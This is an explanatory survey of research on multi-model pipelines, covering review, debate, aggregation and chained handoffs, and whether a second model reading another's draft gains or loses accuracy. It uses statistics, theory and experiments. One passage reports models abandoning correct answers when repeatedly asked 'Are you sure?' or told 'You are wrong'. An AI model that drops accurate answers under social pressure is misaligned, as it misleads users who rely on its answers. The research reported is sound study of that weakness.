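# Does passing one language model's output to another as context improve or harm accuracy?

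## What is passed between models, and what the result is compared with

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Many AI systems now run more than one such model on the same question. A first model writes an answer, a plan or a program, the system copies that text into the input of a second model, and the second model produces the version that the user receives. Designers usually add the second step in the hope of catching mistakes. It sometimes does, but in other cases the second model would have done better with the question alone. Researchers have spent several years working out when the second step helps and when it harms.

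The upstream model supplies a text, called the draft, which may be a bare answer, a solution with reasons or a program. The downstream model receives the draft and then answers the question. A model's solo accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when given only the question.

### Context and its influence

A model's context is all the text it uses to compute the next token: the instructions, the question, any text the system has inserted, and what the model has already written in its reply. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. When the context includes another model's draft, the answer comes from P(answer | question, draft) instead of P(answer | question), and these distributions generally differ. The procedure does not treat the draft as separate background text, and an instruction to disregard the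 draft is processed as more text in the same context.

A draft will therefore have some influence on the downstream model's answer, but that influence may help or harm. The draft may contain a fact or a step that the model would have missed. It may also lower accuracy without being persuasive. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an intuitive explanation. If the original prompt was good, the model's first answer is already about the best it will give to that prompt. Extra text tailors the next answer to a different, combined input, and on a reasoning problem that text may add no new information about the solution. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect to anchoring in people, whose estimates drift towards a number they have just seen even after they learn that it is worthless. The paper suggests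 that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of its context, may predispose the model to reuse pieces of a draft, which is plausible but has not been demonstrated there.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one model drafts an answer and a second reviews it. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), the first model answers a multiple-choice question with two short reasons and a letter. The second model receives the question and this "answer attempt", and is told to identify any errors in the reasoning or the letter and then give its own best answer in the same format. The prompt does not reveal which model wrote the attempt. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini drafts and the much stronger Gemini Flash reviews. Self-correction is the special case in which the same model drafts and reviews.

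In a chain of steps, each model passes a partial result to the next. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, built such a chain for questions that require several linked facts. For example, if the question is which river runs through the birthplace of a certain film's director, a planner splits it into ordered steps, one worker names the director, the next finds the birthplace, a third finds the river, and a final model assembles the answer. If the first worker names the wrong director, all the later steps are based on the wrong person.

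In debate, each model receives the other's draft. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Asked for the total number of gems, one copy of the model answered 225 and another gave the correct answer, 595. The system then gave each copy the other's solution and asked for an updated response. The first copy changed its answer to 560 because it adopted the correct number of rubies but kept a version of its mistake about the emeralds. It reached 595 after another exchange.

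An aggregator is a model that reads several models' answers and writes one final answer. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six openly available models answer each request independently, then passed all six answers to a second layer of models, and repeated the step for a third. They warned the models in the prompt that some of the answers might be biased or incorrect. A single model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, wrote the final version. This system reached a win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, the top single model at the time. A win means that a GPT-4-based judge preferred the response to a reference response, not that the response was correct. Much of the enthusiasm for aggregators rests on scores of this kind, which are only limited evidence about accuracy.

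### Early hopes and an early correction

Two papers from 2023 made these arrangements popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but gains varied widely between tasks. Dialogue, where human or GPT-4 judges picked the version they preferred, improved a great deal, while mathematics improved by between 0 and 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical solutions was that everything looked good, so it had little to revise. A few weeks later, Du and colleagues reported that debate raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 77% to 85%.

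Huang and colleagues later re-examined such results and found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback on whether they are right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

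Some earlier studies reported better results because they used the known correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the system never changed an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K this way. In other work, the problem was an unclear first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback step clearly required all of them. The refined texts covered 67.0% of the concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%.

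Madaan et al. and Huang et al. disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and largely about what a revised answer should be compared with. Madaan et al. also found that the gain in mathematics grew to 5 points or more when an external source could identify wrong answers.

### Five things "better" can mean

In this invented example, a weak model drafts answers to 100 questions, a strong model reviews them, and 76 of the final answers are correct.

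| What the pipeline is compared with | Correct out of 100 | Pipeline's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream model alone | 60 | +16 |
| Downstream model alone | 80 | −4 |
| Better of the two models alone | 80 | −4 |
| Majority vote over three answers from the downstream model | 83 | −7 |
| Downstream model alone, with the pipeline's whole computing budget | 82 | −6 |

If a paper reports only the first row, its result is a success, but anyone who already has access to the strong model has no reason to build the pipeline.

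Now suppose the strong model drafts, the weak one reviews, and this pipeline gets 72 right. That is 12 more than the downstream (weak) model gets alone, but 8 fewer than the upstream (strong) model gets alone. The draft helped the weak model, but the review made the result worse than using the draft unreviewed. Comparing the pipeline with the downstream model alone shows how a draft affects the model that reads it. Deciding whether to run the pipeline requires comparing it with at least the better of the two models alone.

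The gap between baselines can be far larger than in the invented case. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ning and colleagues recorded 33.3% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini alone, 87.4% when Gemini Flash reviewed its drafts, and 89.9% for Gemini Flash alone. The pipeline therefore scored 54 points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone but 2.5 points lower than Gemini Flash alone. Because of this ambiguity, they split such gains into the parts due to the second model solving the problem afresh, the review format, and the draft's content.

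The last two rows of the table concern how much computation each system uses. A pipeline makes several model calls, and several calls can improve accuracy even without any exchange of drafts. In self-consistency, for example, the same model answers a question repeatedly and the most common answer is taken. Du and colleagues found debate more accurate than a majority vote among three answers, whereas Huang and colleagues found it less accurate than a vote among nine, the number of answers the debate had generated. Tran and Kiela instead match thinking tokens, which are all the tokens a system spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. For a budget of B, the single model gets all of B and each of the k workers in a chain gets B/k. Equal budgets are hard to enforce, however. Gemini 2.5's visible reasoning in a single call fell well short of the requested budget, while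 a chain of several calls produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit.

### Counting the answers that change

An accuracy figure doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. A helpful flip is a question that the context turns from wrong to right, and a harmful flip is one that it turns from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues give an example of each, both from GPT-3.5 reviewing its own work. In the first, the model was asked what a host will spend on gift bags. It answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In the second, it was asked what a man who eats two yogurts a day will spend in 30 days if four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75, then labelled this a mistake on review and changed it to a wrong answer.

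The change in accuracy is the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of questions. In Ning and colleagues' results on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini made 17 helpful flips and 11 harmful ones when it reviewed drafts from Gemini Flash Lite, compared with answering alone. The net gain was 6 questions, or 3 percentage points. When Gemini Flash reviewed drafts from GPT-4o-mini, it made 5 helpful flips and 10 harmful ones. The drafts did not cause all of these flips, because the experimenters used the providers' default settings, under which a model usually changes a few answers between attempts even without a draft.

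To judge whether a net change is more than luck, Ning and colleagues use McNemar's test, the standard test for two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same questions. It ignores every question on which both conditions were right or both were wrong. If the draft made no difference on balance, the remaining questions should split about evenly between helpful and harmful, like tosses of a fair coin. With h helpful and b harmful flips, the statistic is

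(|h − b| − 1)² / (h + b),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to the usual threshold of p < 0.05. For 17 against 11 it is 25/28, or 0.89, which gives a p-value of about 0.34. A difference that size would turn up by chance in about a third of experiments in which the draft did nothing. With 28 flips in all, the split would have to reach 20 against 8 to pass, a net gain of 6 points. On a benchmark of 198 questions, then, an effect of 2 or 3 points in either direction will often go undetected, and "not significant" should not be read as "no effect".

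A change reported in percent can be either a percentage-point difference or a relative change. Madaan and colleagues write that GPT-4's preference score in dialogue improved by 49.2%, from 25.4% to 74.6%. That is a difference of 49.2 percentage points, but in relative terms the score nearly tripled. Percentage points are the safer unit in this literature because the models' solo accuracies differ so much.

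### The benchmarks and where current models stand

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public test sets:

- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions across many disciplines. Ning and colleagues used 451 multiple-choice questions from it.
- LiveCodeBench collects competitive programming problems and runs each submitted program against test cases.
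- AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for strong school students in the United States.
- MMLU is a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, with later variants such as MMLU-Redux.
- GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set.

Current models score far above most of those in the studies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing firm, with 96.3%. It gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so a draft could correct at most seven answers and make as many as 191 correct answers wrong. Scores on competition mathematics are also high. Cheng and colleagues selected harder AIME and HMMT problems, which good open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Gemini 3 Pro working alone still got about 99% on those from AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025.

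A model's solo accuracy depends on its prompt and settings, so a pipeline that beats a low solo score may only have made up for a poor prompt or poor settings. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard listed GPT-5-mini at 86.6%. In the experiments of Ning and colleagues, the same model working alone scored 61.1% on LiveCodeBench, with the provider's default settings and a prompt that asked for code with no explanation. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap of about 25 points is larger than many of the effects researchers attribute to drafts.

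## What theory predicts about a passed answer

Whether drafts help overall depends on how often they are correct and on how the downstream model reacts to the correct and the wrong ones. Let p be the share of questions that come with a correct draft. On those questions, the draft raises the downstream model's accuracy above its solo accuracy on the same questions by G. On the others, the wrong draft lowers it by L. Weighting each group by its size gives the overall change:

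change in accuracy = pG − (1 − p)L

The pipeline's net gain is zero when p, the share of correct drafts, equals L/(G + L), the break-even share. If G is 10 points and L is 20 points, two thirds of the drafts must be correct for the pipeline to match the downstream model alone. With 80% correct drafts it gains 4 points, and with 60% it loses 2. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote drafts in Ning and colleagues' experiments, answers about a third of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. At that rate, the pipeline gains only if G is more than twice L.

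The formula is true by definition, so it holds for any set of results. It can predict new results only if G and L stay the same across settings, and there is little reason to expect that. A stronger upstream model changes which questions come with a correct draft, and the questions that gain a correct draft are probably harder. L can also be negative, because a draft with a wrong conclusion may still contain a useful step.

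### Why overlap leaves little to gain

G cannot exceed the downstream model's error rate, when it works alone, on the questions that come with a correct draft. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right alone, and 74 of these are the same questions. The downstream model already gets 74 of the 80 questions with a correct draft right, so the drafts can add at most 6 correct answers, and G is at most 6/80, or 7.5 points. If the two models' mistakes were independent, they would share only 64 correct answers, so the drafts could add up to 16 and G could reach 20 points.

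Overlap between the two models' errors also limits the harm from wrong drafts. In the first case, the draft is wrong on only 6 questions that the downstream model would have answered correctly alone, and in the second case on 16. A downstream model that copied every draft would get every possible gain and every possible loss, so it would be exactly as accurate as the upstream model. To be more accurate than either model alone, it has to accept correct drafts more often than wrong ones on the questions where the two disagree.

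### Repeated handoffs

Now let the answer pass through many reviews. Let r be the repair rate, the chance that a review turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the harm rate, the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a is the accuracy before a review, the accuracy after it is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Accuracy stops changing at r/(r + h), where repairs balance harms, and each review multiplies its distance from that level by 1 − r − h. With r = 20% and h = 5%, the limit is 80%. A pipeline that starts at 90% accuracy drops to 87.5% after one review, while one that starts at 60% rises to 65%. After ten reviews, they are at 80.6% and 78.9%.

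So a further review improves the answers only while their accuracy is below r/(r + h). This is consistent with the first formula, in which better drafts make the pipeline more worthwhile, because the first formula compares the pipeline with the downstream model alone, while the second compares it with the unreviewed draft.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues fitted such chains to single models under repeated questioning in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked a multiple-choice question and then sent the same follow-up nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They estimated the two rates on 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the predictions for the tenth turn under "Think again" were off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and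 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The calculated long-run accuracy was lower than first-answer accuracy by an average of 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points for Gemini.

The long-run figures are extrapolations. Under repeated "Are you sure?" prompts, Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, yet its calculated limit is 25.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy instead rose by about 2 points from about 10%. He et al. suspect that the model was switching answers at random. A model that guessed afresh among five options at every turn would correct 20% of its wrong answers (r = 20%) and abandon 80% of its right ones (h = 80%), so its accuracy would rise to 20% without any better reasoning.

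The follow-up prompts in this experiment pushed the model to change its answer, and when the researchers only repeated the question to Gemini, its accuracy moved by less than 3 points. In a chain of different models, each new model reads a draft it did not write, often with no hint that the draft is wrong. Each model also has its own r and h, so there is no common limit, and the last few models affect the final accuracy most. If no model in the chain can correct the errors on some questions, r is zero for those questions, and the final accuracy does depend on the starting accuracy. The repair rate can also be zero when a chain splits a question into steps and a later worker sees only the previous worker's result. With no repairs and a 5% harm rate at each step, accuracy falls from 100% to 77% after five steps.

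### The information argument

Another line of theory concerns how much information a message can contain. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that anything computed from X alone has no more mutual information with Y than X has. Tran and Kiela apply it to language models, where Y is the correct answer, C is the full context available to a single model, and M is the messages that a multi-model system computes from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), and the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M. The second claim follows because a predictor that has C could compute M itself and then do whatever the next model would have done with it.

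The theorem still allows gains when the upstream model has information that the downstream model lacks, because the draft may then add information about the answer from the upstream model's training. An ideal reader could never do worse with a question and a draft than with the question alone, because it could ignore the draft. The harm that researchers measure must therefore come from the way real models use drafts, which the theorem does not cover.

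Mutual information also doesn't measure the work needed to reach an answer. A mathematics problem usually determines its solution, so a draft adds no information in this sense, but it can still be very useful. For example, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, but a note listing them would save the reader an enormous amount of computation. A model with limited compute can benefit from a draft for the same reason.

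Tran and Kiela discuss a further exception, which arises because the theorem compares M with the full context C, while real models use long or noisy contexts imperfectly. They tested this by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B on questions from the MuSiQue benchmark that require four linked facts. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model was still ahead of the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar crossover, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not.

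On undamaged questions, their comparison at equal thinking budgets mostly favours the single model. These are average accuracies in percent over four models and two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue:

| Thinking tokens | Single model | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
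| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens allow almost no useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens up, the chain scores 3 to 4 points below a single model, while debate nearly matches it. Some individual results differ from these averages. With 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in debate, compared with 41.9% alone and 45.5% alone with a prompt that encouraged longer thinking.

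It is less clear that lost information explains the chain's deficit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, there were 124 questions that only the single model got right and 72 that only the chain got right. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer, which is the kind of loss the argument predicts. But the single model, which passes no messages, lost a correct answer the same way in 9 of the 72.

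*PACE* (2026) restates that the argument holds only if the total reasoning budget is constant and the single model's reasoning does not deteriorate as its context grows. The bound also no longer applies when a task needs separate contexts, external tools or running code. For example, a test result from a program that one model has run is new evidence that a model could not get by rereading the question.

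### Debate with no expected gain

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that under certain assumptions debate neither raises nor lowers a language model's expected accuracy. They model each debater as holding a count for every possible answer and picking an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, the debater adds the answers it has just seen to its counts.

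Suppose five identical debaters each start with 3 counts for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each debater then adds the group's five answers to its counts. On average three of the five will be correct, which brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the chance at 60%. If four happen to be correct, the counts become 7 and 3 and the chance rises to 70%. If only two are, it falls to 50%. The chance of being right is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

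The theorem is about the average debater, but a majority vote can still be more accurate than any single debater. Five independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, produce a correct majority 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for nearly all the gain from debate systems. However, their general guarantee for voting requires large groups. With four options and a 20-point lead for the correct answer over its nearest rival, it applies only above 100 voters, and their main experiments used five.

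The proof requires that each debater's belief in the correct answer equal the average belief of itself and the debaters whose answers it sees. This holds for identical models that all see one another's answers, but generally fails when a weak model is paired with a strong one. In that case, the same algebra puts a debater's expected new belief between its old one and the group's average. Seeing the weaker model's answer therefore always lowers the strong model's expected belief in the correct answer, while the weak model's rises.

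The counting rule is the most doubtful assumption. Real models read the reasons as well as the answers, and valid derivations may persuade them more or less often than flawed ones. Choi and colleagues describe the measured accuracies as essentially flat over five rounds, and on most tasks they were close to flat. But the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B debaters on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like a downward drift than a neutral process.

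Several later papers keep the counting model and change one part of it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights each answer by the debater's stated confidence. If confident answers are more often correct, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique by each debater and finds that the expected belief drifts upward when the critique favours the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the neutral result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats the initial majority vote. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The neutral result holds when a correct answer influences debaters no more than a wrong one does, and whether that is true of a given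 model has to be tested.

### Echo chambers

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) instead assume that a model first infers a hidden concept from the text it has read, roughly an interpretation of the question, and then writes a reply that fits the concept. Each draft answer in the context multiplies a concept's weight by the probability of that draft under the concept. Suppose the question alone makes the right concept four times as likely as a wrong one, and a certain wrong answer is twice as likely under the wrong concept. One draft with that answer cuts the odds in favor of the right concept to two to one. A second makes the odds even, and a third makes the wrong concept twice as likely as the right one.

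The effect multiplies with each similar draft. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of these drafts grows without limit, the reply comes to depend only on the concept they share, and not on the question. They also prove that a debate among many copies of one model settles on a single concept, and that expected accuracy falls as more of the debaters share a misconception.

The central assumption is that once the concept and the model are fixed, the reply does not depend on the question or the drafts. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier treasure-chest debate, in which one copy took a single correct number from the other's solution and kept part of its own mistake. The calculation also treats drafts as independent evidence, even when they come from copies of one model. The echo-chamber theorems apply to very large numbers of drafts, while most systems pass on fewer than ten. The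 proof about misconceptions also makes the convenient assumption that a model with a misconception is equivalent to a model without one that has read an extra misleading message.

Some evidence supports the direction of the effect. When Estornell and Liu showed models eleven answers and varied how many of them agreed, the models became more likely to repeat an answer as its share grew. The prediction that a mix of abilities improves debate has less support, since Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that mixed groups often lost accuracy. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses ideas from physics to predict that a group will suddenly shift to a collective bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the members' initial bias and the randomness in their answers.

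### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement between two models is strong evidence for an answer only if the models seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is correct 98% of the time. Now suppose each model is still 80% accurate but, as in the earlier example, both are right on 74% of the questions and both are wrong on 14%. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, an answer they agree on is correct only 90% of the time.

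The 60% figure comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against one third if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

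How much of this agreement is excessive depends on how often we expect independent models to agree. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two unrelated models will agree more than a simple calculation predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but their random baseline ignores that some wrong options are more tempting than others. For someone deciding whether to trust a second model's agreement, a tempting wrong option weakens the evidence as much as shared training data does.

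A standard formula gives the effective number of independent models as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasters running on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, and ten were equivalent to about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 2.5.

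*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Errors are probably more correlated on forecasts than on other questions, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors also limit what a reviewer can catch. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for marking other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also marked down stronger models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

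## Experiments that separate the draft from the second attempt

When a reviewed answer is better than the draft, the draft may have contributed nothing to it. A reviewer that knows the subject better might have answered correctly from the question alone, or the instruction to look for errors may have made it work more carefully. Comparing accuracy before and after review cannot always distinguish these cases from one in which the reviewer builds on the draft. Ning and colleagues ran the experiment that separates these explanations most directly.

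### Four conditions

They put every question through four conditions and measured the accuracy of each:

- U: the upstream model answers alone.
- D: the downstream model answers alone, with the same prompt.
- N: the downstream model reviews a null draft, a placeholder with the form of a draft and no information about the question.
- R: the downstream model reviews the real draft.

The gain from review then splits into three parts:

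R − U = (D − U) + (N − D) + (R − N)

D − U is the re-solving effect, the second model's solo accuracy minus the first's. N − D is the scaffold effect, the change in accuracy when the second model reviews a null draft instead of answering alone. R − N is the content effect, the change in accuracy when the real draft replaces the null one.

The identity holds for any four numbers because D and N cancel on the right-hand side. The meaning of each part depends on how closely the compared conditions match. They match closely for the content effect, because the two review prompts are identical except for the draft. The scaffold effect is harder to interpret because going from D to N both changes the instruction and adds a placeholder.

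For multiple-choice questions, the null draft has two reasons and a letter, like a real draft. The only reasons given are that the answer does not address the question and that the reasoning is generic. The letter, from A to D, comes from a fixed formula. For programming problems, the null draft is an empty Python function with the required name, or an empty main program, with comments that label it as a placeholder. The multiple-choice version still contains an answer, which is usually wrong. If this makes a reviewer more likely to choose that letter, N falls and the real draft looks more useful than it is.

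Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models. In pair 1, Gemini Flash Lite drafted and GPT-5-mini reviewed. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini drafted and Gemini Flash reviewed. They then swapped the roles in both pairs, so that the stronger model drafted for the weaker one. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench, which supplied 1,054 programming problems.

Because of the swap, each model answered each set twice on its own with the same prompt. The two scores differed by at most 1.6 points, a rough indication of the noise between runs.

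### Multiple choice, from weak to strong

This table shows the percentage of correct answers. The changes from one column of percentages to the next are the re-solving, scaffold and content effects.

| Questions | Upstream → downstream | Upstream alone | Downstream alone | Null draft reviewed | Real draft reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
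| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 |

In the second row, the whole 54-point gain from review comes from having a better model answer the question. Re-solving adds 56.6 points, the scaffold adds 0.5, and the draft's content takes away 3.0.

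None of the four content effects is statistically significant, and Ning and colleagues describe them as near zero, but the data are also compatible with larger effects. The flip counts give rough 95% intervals of −0.2 to +9.2 points for GPT-5-mini on GPQA and −6.7 to +0.7 for Gemini Flash. The direction of the effect also differed between the two models. Over both question sets together, GPT-5-mini gained 60 correct answers and lost 43 when given real drafts instead of null drafts, while Gemini Flash gained 37 and lost 54. One possible reason is that Gemini Flash was reading drafts from a far weaker model, whereas the model that wrote GPT-5-mini's drafts was only 5 to 15 points behind it.

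The paper's significance tests cover the three effects separately, so they omit R against D, the comparison with the stronger model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini Flash got 188 questions right alone and 169 with GPT-4o-mini's drafts. With the drafts, 33 answers changed from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong. McNemar's statistic is 3.81, just below the 3.84 needed for significance.

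A larger experiment suggests that the small losses are real. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of publicly downloadable models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters each, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their answers did not vary randomly between attempts.

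On the knowledge questions, the stronger model of a pair scored an average of 1.7 points lower when it reviewed the weaker model's draft than when it answered alone (95% interval 1.1 to 2.3). Averaged over all four kinds of task, it scored 3.1 points lower.

One of Zhang and Shrestha's cases shows how such a loss happens. The question asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes do, and the largest below 1,000 is 31², or 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. But when it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote down the correct limit of 31, copied Llama's list ending at 29, and answered 10.

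Across the 48 pairs, on questions that only the stronger model answered correctly when each model worked alone, the stronger model was still correct just 40% of the time after reading the weaker model's draft. More than half of its new errors repeated the draft's wrong answer.

Zhang and Shrestha also had some of the models review their own answers with the same prompt. This changed accuracy by at most 5 questions out of 500 in mathematics and knowledge, so the review prompt alone did almost no damage there. Of 961 correct answers to questions that the other model had missed, the models kept 916 when they reviewed their own drafts and 524 when they read the other model's. Since their own drafts were all right on these questions and the other model's were all wrong, the comparison can't show whether a wrong draft does more harm when it comes from another model.

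### Multiple choice, from strong to weak

With the roles reversed, the draft becomes much more useful to its reader.

| Questions | Upstream → downstream | Upstream alone | Downstream alone | Null draft reviewed | Real draft reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 77.3 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 |
| GPQA | Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 57.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 18.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
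| Humanity's Last Exam | Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 22.0 |

The content effect is large and significant in every row except the third, where only 18% of the drafts were correct, so there were few correct answers to pass on. On GPQA, Gemini Flash's drafts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 34.3% to 57.6%. But 89.9% of the drafts were correct, and GPT-4o-mini could have matched that by copying the answer letter. Its review reduced the number of correct answers from 178 to 114. In all four rows, accuracy after review was lower than the upstream model's accuracy on its own.

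All four weak reviewers scored slightly lower with the null draft than alone. None of these drops is significant, but they could mean that the placeholder's letter misled the reviewers a little. Measuring the benefit against solo accuracy is safer. For GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, this gives a benefit of 23 points, compared with a content effect of 27.

Zhang and Shrestha also found that weaker reviewers lowered accuracy, but by much less. Accuracy after review was about 9 points above the weaker model's solo accuracy and only 1.6 points below the stronger model's. The models in their pairs were closer in ability, with a gap that averaged 10.7 points and was never more than 40, whereas GPT-4o-mini was 56 points behind Gemini Flash.

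The prompts may also have contributed. Zhang and Shrestha told the reviewer that the solution might be correct and that it should keep the solution if so. Ning and colleagues gave their reviewer no such instruction and showed it two short reasons instead of a full solution. No experiment here tests these differences separately.

In 8 of Zhang and Shrestha's 48 pairs, a weaker reviewer made the final answers significantly more accurate than the stronger model's alone. In seven of these, the two models were within 7 points of each other. These reviewers left correct drafts alone more often than equally close reviewers that did harm. When only the upstream model had solved the question, they kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 72% for the harmful reviewers. They were no better at inserting correct answers of their own.

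### Programming

The programming results look quite different:

| Upstream → downstream | Upstream alone | Downstream alone | Null draft reviewed | Real draft reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 59.5 | 52.2 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

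In the first row, GPT-5-mini scores 22.8 points higher when it reviews a draft than when it works alone, but it scores higher still when the draft is an empty stub. The 22.8-point gain is the sum of a scaffold effect of +25.9 points and a content effect of −3.1. In the second row, the scaffold effect is +42.9 points and the content effect is −7.9. Both negative content effects are statistically significant.

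When the stronger model writes the draft, the content effect becomes positive, at +3.2 points with Flash Lite as the reader and +25.1 points with GPT-4o-mini. In both cases, the reviewed programs were more accurate than those either model wrote alone. On multiple-choice questions, review never beat both models when the stronger model drafted.

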